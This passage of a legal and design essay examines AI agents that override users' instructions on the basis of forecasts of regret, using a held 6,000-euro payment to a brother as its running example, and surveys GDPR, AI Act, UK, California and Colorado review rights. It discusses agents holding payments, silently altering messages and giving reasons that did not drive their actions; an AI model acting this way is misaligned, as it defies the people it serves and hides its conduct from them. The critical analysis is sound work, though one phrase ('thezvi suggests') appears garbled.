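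An override undermines this defence. Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaches the GDPR by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. When the agent uses two years of her messages to decide against her instruction, it is hard to argue that the company is just doing what she asked. The company could reply that she chose a product that works this way. The setup agreement would then matter, but the company would still have designed the forecast.

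The argument doesn't work for an agent that runs entirely on her own computer, using an open model she downloaded. No company handles her data in that case, and the GDPR places duties on controllers and processors but no comparable duties on people who only write software. She could switch the agent off, but she might have nobody to appeal to. No court has identified the controller of an override, so it is unknown how much of this reasoning a court would accept.

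### Consent at sign-up and the other exceptions

The contract exception fits overrides badly. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which concerned the GDPR's general rule on contracts, the Court of Justice held that processing is necessary only if it is objectively indispensable to a purpose integral to the contract. The woman's contract is for an agent that carries out her instructions, and it can do that without holding her payments. A company that openly sells an agent to restrain impulsive spending has a stronger case, but it would still have to explain why asking her again would not have been enough.

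The exception for decisions authorised by law would apply only if a law allowed the override. The GDPR's preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as examples of what such a law might allow. A bank that holds a payment because it suspects a scam could therefore be in a much stronger position than an agent that holds one because it predicts the person will regret it.

That leaves explicit consent, which must be freely given, specific and informed. A customer who agrees to "help with my finances" has not given specific or informed consent to a blocked gift. A clearer request would be more likely to qualify, such as "If I try to send a relative more than 5,000 euros and you think I'll regret it, hold the payment for 24 hours." If the company provided agents only to customers who accepted overrides, their consent might not be freely given.

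Even valid consent may end before the override, because the GDPR lets people withdraw it at any time and requires that withdrawing it be as easy as giving it. When the agent announces the hold and the woman replies "send it anyway", she has arguably withdrawn her consent. If so, consent can justify holding the payment only until she answers.

The counterargument is that she consented so that the agent would not give way at once. On this view, she has disagreed with one application of her rule but left the rule in place. But thezvi suggests considerable friction before people can undo an earlier rule. If the company relied on consent, that friction would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR, because she set up the rule in one sentence. No court has decided whether a later instruction withdraws an earlier consent to being overridden.

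### What she can ask for after an override

If Article 22 applies, the woman can ask for reasons, because Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In C-203/22 (February 2025), a customer who had been refused a phone contract wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had judged her creditworthiness. The Court of Justice held that this means a controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data to reach the result.

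The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. In the savings example, the company might tell the woman that the agent would have sent 2,000 euros, or that it would have sent the full amount to a landlord.

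The words "actually applied" are important if the agent runs on a language model, which can produce a plausible reason for its behaviour that did not influence what it did. Asking the agent why it held the payment would not reliably meet the Court's standard. The company would need some record of the forecast and how the agent used it.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, as SCHUFA had before it. The Court held that a controller cannot refuse an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. The controller must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever it would reveal a secret. A company could therefore keep its source code from the woman but would find it hard to conceal that her brother's name had triggered the hold.

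Under Anthropic's published rules, Claude may decline a task without giving reasons. If the refusal were an Article 22 decision, the customer could still demand reasons from the controller. Otherwise, she would have a weaker right to a copy of her personal data. That copy should include any stored forecast about her but might not explain it.

She also has the right to have a person review the decision, to give her side and to contest the result. The GDPR does not specify how thoroughly the reviewer must reconsider the decision, or whether the payment should go out in the meantime. The rent is due in three days, but while the controller must act on her request without undue delay, it can take up to a month, and can extend that by two more months if requests are complex or numerous.

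### Correcting a forecast

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have inaccurate data rectified. A forecast about someone is very likely personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them were personal data, which showed that the term includes opinions and assessments. But the candidate could not use the right of rectification to replace his wrong answers with correct ones. The Court judged accuracy by the purpose of the data, and exam answers are meant to record what the candidate knew at the time.

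The woman can most easily challenge the information behind the forecast. If the agent has recorded her savings as 7,000 euros when she has 70,000, the company must correct this ordinary error. If the record is incomplete, she can add a statement that she promised her mother to look after her brother. The company would have to store the statement, but the GDPR does not specify how much weight to give the promise in a new forecast.

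The 80% forecast itself is harder to correct. She can say that she will not regret the payment, but an accurate 80% forecast allows a 20% chance of that. A better argument is that the company's forecasts are badly calibrated. If only half of the customers with an 80% forecast regretted their payments, the figure would overstate her chance of regret as well as theirs. The company could answer that it accurately recorded what its model predicted, much as the examiner recorded a genuine opinion. No court has decided whether a forecast of someone's future values can be inaccurate under the GDPR.

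If she contests the accuracy of the data, she can also use Article 18 to require the company to restrict its use of them for as long as it needs to check them. With few exceptions, the company may then only store the data. This could help her more than a correction, because an agent that cannot use its forecast no longer has a reason for the hold. Using Article 18 this way would be unusual, and it depends on the company accepting that there is something to check.

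Small overrides may be easier to challenge under the right to object in Article 21, because that right does not require a significant effect. If the company relies on its legitimate interests to justify its forecasting, a customer can object for reasons specific to her situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If the company relies on her consent, she does not have this right, but she can withdraw her consent.

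### How the Digital Omnibus would change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The right not to be subject to automated decisions would become a list of cases in which companies and authorities may make them. The three exceptions and the safeguards would stay. After *SCHUFA*, the new form might make little practical difference, since both versions ban whatever the exceptions do not allow. Still, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed signs that governments would reject it. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that an early compromise in the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the new structure.

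The Commission's change to the contract exception matters more for overrides. The exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means." At present, a customer might argue that an automated hold was unnecessary because an employee could have looked at the payment. The new wording would rule out that argument, but she could still make the stronger one that her contract did not require anybody to hold the payment.

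A later compromise from 21 May, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), also amended Article 22 but still began with the right not to be subject to automated decisions, then listed the exceptions and repeated the three safeguards. Recital 38 appears to keep the Commission's view that a controller may automate a decision that a human could make. Under the recital, controllers should also use the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions. That could help people challenge overrides, because a request for confirmation is less intrusive than a hold and will often prevent as much regret.

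The same draft would let companies charge for requests, or refuse them, if they could show that the person had an abusive intention. Its recital 35 does not treat repeated requests as automatically excessive, which is useful for someone whose agent overrides her every week, since she might need to ask for reasons just as often.

After a failed attempt in June, the Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The May wording is only a rough guide to the mandate because the Council revised other parts of the package in between. Some signs suggest that the Council did not want a major change to Article 22. In June, the member state chairing the talks listed the draft's main GDPR simplifications in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). It did not include Article 22 in the list, and it warned against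 substantive revisions of the GDPR's core principles. The summary of the October mandate in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* also omits Article 22.

One of the revised parts, a clause on AI, could make value forecasts easier to justify. It supports companies that rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop or operate AI. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) reports that the Council moved the clause into a recital in May and restored it to the main text in September as Article 88 bis. *A Tempting Shortcut* interprets "operate" to include what users type into a system, and expresses concern that the clause would settle in advance part of what a company should have to prove case by case.

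The privacy group noyb goes further in *AI* (2026), describing the clause as a general permission for AI companies, with no real safeguards beyond existing duties and rights, such as the right to object. On either reading, the clause concerns using data to make a forecast. An agent that acted on the forecast would still need one of Article 22's exceptions if doing so significantly affected its user.

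The European Parliament had not agreed its position when the Council adopted the mandate, and negotiations cannot begin until it does. A draft report from its civil liberties and industry committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier civil liberties text proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy, which noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses. EU leaders had asked for a deal on the whole package by the end of 2026. People must rely on the current Article 22 until any new rules take effect.

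## Review rights in the AI Act, Britain, California and Colorado

Several laws besides Article 22 help people question an automated decision, but some specify the process in much more detail than others. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals need a right to contest decisions about themselves, in addition to the system-wide measures, such as audits, that US proposals mostly relied on at the time. They sort such rights along two dimensions, which can be used to compare these laws.

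The first is how much of the procedure lawmakers settle in advance. A contestation *rule* fixes details such as the form of notice and the deadlines for complaining and replying. A contestation *standard* grants only a right to contest, and the details are worked out later, often by the company whose decision is in dispute.

The second dimension is whether the law also provides grounds for a challenge. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) explains that *substantive* contestation combines a process with specific grounds, while *procedural* contestation may offer only the process. The two dimensions give four types, illustrated here with hypothetical laws on held payments.

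| | Procedural | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The company must answer any challenge within 24 hours | The company must answer within 24 hours and release the payment if the forecast used wrong data |
| Standard | The customer may contest a hold | The customer may contest an unreasonable hold |

The US Fair Credit Billing Act, one of Kaminski and Urban's case studies, is close to a substantive rule. It lists the billing errors that a cardholder can dispute and gives her 60 days to do so. Article 22 is closer to a procedural standard, since it lets people contest a decision without specifying what would make it wrong. In the savings example, a standard would let the company choose a procedure that takes longer than the three days before the rent is due.

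The four laws below are mainly procedural.

| Law | Trigger | What the person gets | Reviewer | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on a listed high-risk system | An explanation | None | 2 August 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is unclear |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a right to contest | Someone acting for the controller | 5 February 2026 |
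| California's privacy regulations | A significant decision in one of five fields, with little or no human involvement | Notice, an explanation, and either an opt-out or a human appeal | Someone who can overturn the decision, if the company offers an appeal | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | An adverse decision in one of seven fields that automated technology materially influenced | Notice, correction of data and human review | A trained person with authority, where commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027 |

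### The EU's right to an explanation

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI systems. Under *Article 86*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, people can ask for an explanation when a *deployer*, the organisation using an AI system, bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not require anyone to reconsider it.

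Article 86 is broader than Article 22 in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a human makes with an AI's help. But it applies only if EU law does not already provide the same right, so people affected by a decision that falls under Article 22 would normally use the GDPR to get the reasons for it.

A recent delay to other parts of the AI Act makes it unclear when people can use this right. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists the original start date as 2 August 2026. In July, the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the proposed GDPR changes. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that this law postpones the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. For the systems relevant to Article 86, those obligations now begin on 2 December 2027. Article 86 itself is in Chapter IX, and Future of Privacy Forum's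 *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) reports that the general start date did not change for provisions without dates of their own, so on a plain reading the right already applies.

The test for deciding which systems are high-risk is in section 1 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which does not apply yet. A deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until it does, so there is nothing to explain. The counterargument is that Article 86, which creates the right to an explanation, refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that list already exists. Even if the counterargument succeeds, the right will be hard to use for now. Deployers do not have to tell people that they are using a high-risk system to make decisions about them until section 3 applies in December 2027, so people may not know before then that they can ask for an explanation.

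BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation alone may not be enough. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) analysed 168 legal cases and found that challenges made without access to the evidence succeeded only about 9% of the time, though some of those challengers may have had weaker cases. Stewart gives the example of a person who learns that "your risk score was 0.73". A customer who is told she has an 80% chance of regret is in much the same position, because she knows the number but cannot check how the company got it.

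### Britain allows more automated decisions

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, under its original title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

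If the woman in the savings example lived in London, the company would not normally need her explicit consent or a contract that made the hold necessary. It would still need a legal basis for processing her data, but its legitimate interests might be enough. If the forecast relied on sensitive data, such as messages about her health or religion, conditions much like those in Article 22 would apply.

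Article 22B also stops a company from making a significant automated decision if it processes the data on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance. One of these purposes is safeguarding vulnerable people. A company therefore could not rely on that basis to have an agent automatically block a customer's payment, even if it believed she was vulnerable.

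Under Article 22C, the company must inform people about significant automated decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The duty to inform should make it harder for a company to defend overriding someone's wishes without telling them. The article sets a procedural standard, with no deadlines or grounds for a challenge.

Article 22D lets ministers specify how and when companies must provide the safeguards. Ministers can also decide, subject to Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful human involvement and which kinds of decision are significant. For example, they could declare that a decision to hold a customer's own money is always or never significant.

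### California's opt-out and human appeal

Urban chaired the California Privacy Protection Agency when it submitted the state's rules on automated decisions for approval (California Office of Administrative Law, *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). The rules detail what companies must tell people, so they are close to a procedural rule.

They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a briefing from a law firm, a company can claim human involvement only if the reviewer meets three conditions:

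- The reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- The reviewer has authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This test weakens the argument that the customer herself is the human involved because she can release her payment with one tap. She has the authority to change the result, but she could hardly analyse an 80% forecast if the company had not told her what it meant or what it was based on. The company would have a better argument if it showed her the evidence first, although the test seems to be written for a company's own reviewers.

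When the technology makes a significant decision, the company must give notice beforehand and explain the decision in plain language on request. It must also usually let people opt out. Taft notes that companies will probably need another process for those who do. This could be expensive for a lender, which would need employees to assess loan applications. When an AI would override a customer's instruction, the alternative is to follow the instruction.

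The company does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. This exception could leave people much worse off when an agent overrides their wishes. Instead of telling the company once that she did not want an agent acting on forecasts of her regret, a customer might have to challenge each override after it happened, and some successful appeals would come too late.

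### Colorado's conditional right to review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the state's 2024 AI law. It applies if an automated output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, even if an employee makes the final choice.

Colorado's bill gives a company 30 days after an adverse outcome to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. People can then ask to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output. The reviewer must also consider relevant primary evidence and not simply default to that output.

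However, the company has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the bill does not define. A company whose agent overrides thousands of people a day could claim that it cannot afford to review every case, so the companies that override people most often could have the best excuse for not reviewing their decisions.

The right to correction also excludes opinions, predictions and scores. The woman could therefore have a wrong bank balance corrected, but not the 80% forecast. She might still persuade a reviewer to give the forecast less weight. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), Kerry Thornhill makes a similar distinction between correcting data and questioning a company's reliance on an inference. Thornhill has asked Colorado to require reasons specific to each decision when it writes the rules implementing the law.

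People cannot sue under the new law, because only the state attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, if a violation seems fixable, the attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before suing. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the attorney general's department would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee.

For now, even the attorney general cannot enforce either law. *Automated Decisions: State Requirements And Federal Challenges* (2026), a briefing published by The Legal 500, describes an April 2026 federal court order in a challenge to the 2024 law. The order bars the attorney general from starting investigations or other enforcement over violations of either law that occur before a cut-off date. That date is 14 days after the court rules on a request to block enforcement. The challenger has 28 days to file the request once Colorado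 adopts its final rules, and Colorado had not adopted them when the briefing appeared in November.

The order does not invalidate the law, so companies must still comply from 1 January 2027. But the state cannot enforce the law against them for violations during this period, even after the period ends. If a company ignored a customer's request for review in January, she could not enforce her right under this law, though she could still use others, such as those against discrimination.

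### Most everyday overrides fall outside these laws

All four laws exclude most automated decisions, largely on purpose. techUK's *Briefing on automated decision making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* describes most uses as low-risk, such as personalising a service or speeding up logins. California's agency narrowed an earlier draft to focus on what Coblentz, a law firm, calls core life opportunities, such as getting a job or a loan. These limits suit routine processing, since few people want a formal notice every time a website reorders its menu, but they also exclude most decisions in which an agent refuses to do what its user asked.

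Article 86 probably does not cover the savings example. Annex III includes credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), but predicting whether a woman will regret giving away her own money is a different task. There might also be no deployer to ask for an explanation. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and the company could argue that she was the one using the agent. A bank that ran the agent on its customers' accounts would have a weaker argument.

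In Britain, as under Article 22, she would have to show that the hold affected her significantly. She might have a stronger claim in California, where the regulations count transmitting funds as a financial service. If the agent's company moved the money itself, refusing to send it would look like denying her that service. But if the agent only operated her bank's website, the company could reply that the bank was still willing to make the payment.

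Colorado's law also covers financial services, and it counts a decision that materially restricts access to one as an adverse outcome. It exempts chatbots that only provide information, recommendations or other content, if their makers do not intend them for consequential decisions and prohibit that use. The exemption probably would not apply to an agent that controls payments, because it does more than provide content. But the company could wait 30 days to tell her about the decision, and by then her brother would be almost a month late with his rent.

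A smaller override is easier to classify. Suppose she asks the agent to book a weekend in Lisbon for 400 euros, and it declines because it predicts she would be happier at home. Travel is not a listed field in Annex III of the AI Act or in the California or Colorado rules, and Colorado also excludes low-stakes and routine decisions that do not materially affect access to a listed service. Britain has no list of fields, but missing a weekend trip would rarely be as significant as a change to someone's legal rights.

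Her reason for travelling could change the answer in Britain, because the British test depends on the effect of the decision. If she wanted to go to Lisbon to see her dying father, missing the trip could affect her more than the delayed payment would. The lists in California and Colorado would still exclude the decision. If she were travelling to a job interview, the case would be closer in Colorado, which covers actions that relate to a person's access to employment, although the agent would not be deciding whether she got the job.

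A law designed for overrides could instead apply whenever an agent refused a clear instruction because of a value forecast, whatever the subject. It would cover the Lisbon trip but also a refusal to order dessert, so most cases would need a much lighter process than a formal appeal. Under current laws, the traveler's best option is usually to book the trip herself, if the agent tells her about the refusal while seats are still available.

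## What the system must record and tell the person

A person can contest a decision only if she knows about it and someone can still work out how it was made. Both depend on choices developers make before anyone complains. Almada (2019) argues in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* that a legal right to human intervention has practical limits even when it is clear which decisions it covers. People may lack the information they need to use the right, and the human who intervenes may be biased. Almada therefore wants developers to treat the means of contesting a decision as a requirement at every stage of a system's life, an approach called *contestability by design*.

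In the savings example, suppose the company opens an appeals desk a year after launching the agent. If the agent never stored its forecast, the reviewer will find 6,000 euros in an account but no record of the 80% figure. Asking the agent for its reasons would not reliably recover it. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) argues that contesting a decision is more than getting a human to intervene or objecting to the result. The customer and the reviewer need something specific to argue about, which only the system can supply.

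### Five features of a contestable system

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) describes five features that make an AI system contestable and who uses each one. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the savings agent.

| Feature | Who uses it | Example for the savings agent |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Developers, to constrain the system | The agent may hold a payment for up to 24 hours but may never change the amount or recipient |
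| Interactive controls | Staff and the people affected | The customer can turn forecasting off, either completely or for payments to family |
| Explanations | The people affected | A notice gives the forecast, the evidence and the assumptions behind it |
| Intervention requests | The people affected and third parties acting for them | A button sends the case to an employee who can release the payment |
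| Tools for scrutiny | The people affected and third parties | The company publishes its error rates and lets auditors inspect its records |

The controls matter more for overrides than for most automated decisions. A lender cannot let applicants approve their own loans, so it gives the controls to its staff. The savings agent handles the customer's own money, and if she turns forecasting off, it does what she asks. This is probably the cheapest of the five safeguards for the company to provide, but it helps only people who know that forecasting is on. If the company turns it on by default, many customers will discover the switch only after their first override. Someone who asked the agent to stop her gambling might also want the switch to be harder to reach late at night.

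Built-in safeguards protect people who never complain. One of Alfrink's examples is an external system that challenges the first system's decisions. For the savings agent, this could be a separate program that releases any held payment if the customer has not received a notice.

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) point out in *Designing for Contestation* that reviewing individual decisions may not reveal a bias built into an algorithm, and that audits may work better for this. For example, an auditor with thousands of records could notice that the agent holds gifts to relatives abroad twice as often as gifts to relatives nearby, which a customer could not tell from a single held payment.

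The framework comes from a review of academic papers, and the researchers left practical testing for later work. It is a sensible checklist, but it does not show that a system with all five features would correct more of its mistakes.

### Why a silent override defeats every later right

Lyons and colleagues use Australian administrative law as a model for contesting algorithms. Good practice in that system is to warn a person before making a decision that will probably go against her, so that she can respond. After the decision, she receives notice of it and of how to start a review, and she can ask for a statement of reasons.

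If the agent doesn't tell the woman that it held her payment, she can't contest the decision. If she thinks the payment went out on Tuesday, she has no reason to ask why it was held, correct the data, appeal before the deadline or ask an employee to release the money before Friday, even though she still has her legal rights.

Alterations are especially hard to notice because the agent carries out something resembling the request. In Yang's experiment with the altered letter, three-quarters of participants sent it even though they had the full text in front of them. People are even less likely to catch a change in something they never see, such as a message the agent sends directly.

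If nobody complains, the company may also wrongly conclude that its customers are happy with the agent's forecasts. The agent may count the hold as evidence that the woman prefers saving to helping her brother if the log shows only that she kept her savings, and this could distort its next forecast.

Logging instructions and actions outside the forecasting system and comparing them would be more reliable than requiring the agent to report its overrides, because the agent might not classify what it did as an override. If the woman asks the agent to send 6,000 euros and nothing has left her account by Wednesday, the mismatch triggers a notice. This would work well for payments and bookings, which have amounts and dates to compare, but badly for an email that the agent has softened, since any draft differs somewhat from the instruction.

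Even people who know about a decision may not challenge it. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, in which 230 people had appealed against a platform's decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who did not appeal said they did not know how or did not expect a reply. A notice therefore needs to tell people how to challenge the decision as well as what happened.

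To avoid sending too many notices, an agent could mark small changes where they occur, for example by highlighting a sentence it softened, and send alerts only for changes that affect money or deadlines. It could also make fewer small changes, since a change too minor to mention is probably too minor to justify overriding the user's instructions.

### What an override record would contain

An override record stores what the person asked for, what the system predicted and what it did. The statement of reasons in Australian law is a useful starting point. According to Lyons and colleagues, such a statement should contain findings on the important facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision.

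The Houston school district used a statistical system to evaluate teachers and to end some of their contracts. The company that designed it treated its source code and methods as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that this violated the teachers' right to due process, because they had too little information to challenge the terminations meaningfully.

The table shows a possible record for the savings example, with invented details. The record includes some fields that a loan decision would not need.

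| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stated wish | "Send 6,000 euros from my savings to my brother," Tuesday, 10:05 |
| Deadline | Friday, when his rent is due |
| Prediction | She would regret sending the money; no estimate of whether she would regret not sending it |
| Condition of reflection | A few quiet days considering the facts |
| Confidence | 80% |
| Track record | None; the company has not followed up similar payments |
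| Threshold | 75% for all payments above 1,000 euros |
| Evidence about her | Savings of 7,000 euros; a message in January about wanting to save more |
| Evidence about other people | Surveys of people who gave large sums to relatives |
| Agreement between models | 13 of 20 comparable models would have held the payment |
| System version | The model, settings and prompt in use on Tuesday |
| Action | The agent held the payment without asking her first |
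| Notice | Sent Tuesday, 10:06; opened Tuesday, 12:30 |
| Outcome | Blank until she sends or cancels the payment, or a reviewer decides |

Some of these entries would embarrass the company because they show that the prediction covers only half of the choice and that nobody has checked whether an 80% forecast is reliable. A reviewer could quickly see both problems from the entries, but not from the 80% figure alone.

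A forecast can rest mostly on evidence about other people, so the record separates that from evidence about the woman herself. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares language models' answers with the overall results of the World Values Survey. It warns that rules of thumb that help with forecasting may also encode stereotypes, especially about religion, gender roles and attitudes to minorities. If the agent's main evidence is how women of her age and nationality tend to feel about family and money, she should be able to see that.

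The record should include the system version because companies change their models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* ties its exact scores to particular model snapshots for this reason. If the company reran the forecast a month later, it might get 65% even if nothing about the woman had changed. The record should therefore also store Tuesday's output, along with enough information to investigate it.

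Some agents could not fill in this record. A language model, for example, might decline to send the money without calculating a probability or comparing it with a threshold. The simplest safeguard would be to let an agent override a request only after it has completed the record. An agent that could not complete it would have to ask the user or follow her instruction.

### What common explanations reveal

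Companies often explain automated decisions with *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change to a person's data that would have led to a different result. A lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned $5,000 more. These explanations are easy to produce and understand, but according to recent research, they are a weak basis for challenging a decision.

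*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines counterfactuals and two other common explanation methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour near one case to estimate which way each factor pushed the result. Anchors looks for a short rule that is nearly always enough to produce the same decision in similar cases.

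A model trained on data about 1,000 German loan applicants rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for a larger loan helped. Something is clearly wrong with this model, but the explanation does not show that the rejection was wrong, because the mistake may be that the model would have accepted the larger loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this limit is general. Even if a person is right about how the model should behave, a conflict between her intuition and one of these explanations shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case.

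Their counterexample for counterfactuals describes each applicant by a single number, *x*, which equals their true chance of repaying. The lender wants to approve people whose chance is at least 0.5. Its flawed model estimates the chance as 2*x* for anyone below 0.5, so it approves people just above 0.25. An applicant at 0.2 is refused and learns that 0.26 would have been enough. She is right that two such similar people should get the same decision, but the correct decision is to refuse both.

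The savings agent might explain that it would have sent the full 6,000 euros to a landlord. The woman could reasonably reply that giving her brother the money for his rent is much the same thing. The company could agree with her and start holding payments to landlords.

Counterfactuals are better suited to *recourse*, which means helping a person change something to get a different result. A rejected borrower might pay off a debt and apply again. After an override, recourse usually means changing the request, for example to paying the landlord directly. That could solve the woman's problem by Friday, but it also trains her to ask for what fits the forecast, and so to express different values from the ones the agent is supposed to serve.

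Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are somewhat more positive about counterfactuals, partly because they apply a less demanding test. They ask whether an explanation reveals a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it justifies overturning the decision.

Huang and Grote find that the answer depends on the type of error. Counterfactuals can be powerful evidence of discrimination. If the savings agent would have sent the money had the woman been 40 instead of 75, she has a strong reason to demand a review, whatever else influenced the forecast.

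They can also help when a generally accurate model does not fit one person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan, Yaojun, whose diet leads a model to predict that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets can lead to fatigue through a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and tends to have too much iron. If he learns that his diet drove the prediction, he can explain why it is probably wrong, provided he knows enough about iron, fatigue and his own condition.

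Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find wrong data. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She would discover the error if the bank happened to tell her what debt-to-income ratio would have been low enough. If it told her what job history would have qualified instead, she would learn nothing useful. The bank could find the error more reliably by showing her the data and asking whether they were correct.

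The table applies these findings to the savings agent and adds two problems that are specific to value forecasts.

| Possible error | What a counterfactual would reveal | A more reliable approach |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast depends on her age | The error, if she receives the right counterfactual | Let her test the effect of her age |
| She differs from most customers | The pattern that may not fit her | Let her explain why she is different |
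| Her savings balance is wrong | The error, if the counterfactual mentions savings | Show her the balance |
| The agent assumes an unsuitable condition of reflection | Usually nothing | State the condition |
| The threshold is too low | Usually nothing | State the threshold and who chose it |

Counterfactuals usually miss the last two problems because they vary the person's data and leave the company's choices alone.

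The company can also choose which counterfactual to provide, since many can be true at once, and some are much more useful to the company than to the customer. The savings agent could truthfully tell the woman that it would have sent 2,000 euros without mentioning that it would have sent the full amount if she were younger. Checking every possibility soon becomes impractical, because testing ten personal characteristics, alone and in every combination, would take 1,023 counterfactuals even if each had only one alternative.

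Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the system. The woman could ask what would have happened if she had been younger, had more savings or wanted to help a sister. They limit the number because unlimited access could let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. They leave open how much such help should cost. A case worker might be reasonable for a mortgage but is hard to imagine for a restaurant order.

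Companies also worry that people who understand a model will manipulate it. This objection is weaker for overrides. A borrower who games a credit model may cost the lender money, but a woman who learns that labelling a payment "rent" gets it through has only gotten her own agent to follow her instructions. The concern is more serious if she had asked the agent to restrain her, or if the same system also screens for scams and a fraudster could tell her which label to use.

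### Evidence that could change the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three types of evidence that can justify overturning a decision by the decision-maker's own standards: disagreement between equally good models, incorrect data, and relevant evidence that the model ignored.

Disagreement between models matters because a developer could usually have built many that fit the data equally well, and the choice between them may depend on something as arbitrary as a random seed. In the override record, 13 of 20 such models would have held the payment and 7 would have sent it. Whichever decision was right given the available information, at least 7 models were wrong, so a model picked at random from the group had at least a 35% chance of being wrong. In general, the smaller share estimates a lower limit on the chance of error.

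That is useful to know about a forecast with a stated confidence of 80%. However, agreement among the models proves much less than disagreement. All 20 could agree and still be wrong because none had information about the woman's promise to her mother. Training several models also costs money, and a company that rents a large language model cannot retrain it 20 times. It could repeat the forecast with different prompts or models, but this would only approximate the test that Freiesleben and colleagues describe.

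For incorrect data, they recommend showing people what the system has on file and letting them try corrected values. If the agent would have sent the money had it recorded her savings as 70,000 euros, and that is her real balance, the company has no good reason to keep holding the payment unless it doubts its own model.

Ignored evidence is harder to handle. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra information cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the model makes the best possible use of it. Real models may not use it that well, and most have no way to take in an arbitrary new fact. The person then has to convince someone that her evidence changes the prediction. For example, the woman would have to explain why a promise to her mother makes regret less likely.

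She has one advantage over a loan applicant, whose promise to repay is only weak evidence that the loan will be repaid. A value forecast predicts what a person would think after reflection, so if the woman thinks about the payment until Thursday and still wants to send it, she has given the agent something very close to what it was trying to predict. To dismiss this evidence, the agent would need a good reason to believe that she had not really reflected.

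All of this assumes the company wants to make the right decision. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their account relies on the two sides having compatible goals, and that many real disputes are adversarial. A company that earns money on its customers' balances might not look hard for evidence that it should allow a payment.

### What a useful explanation would say

A good explanation of a value forecast would cover the evidence about the person, the condition of reflection, the confidence and what would have changed the result. It should also be short enough to read on a phone. The company could keep the full record available behind a notice like this one:

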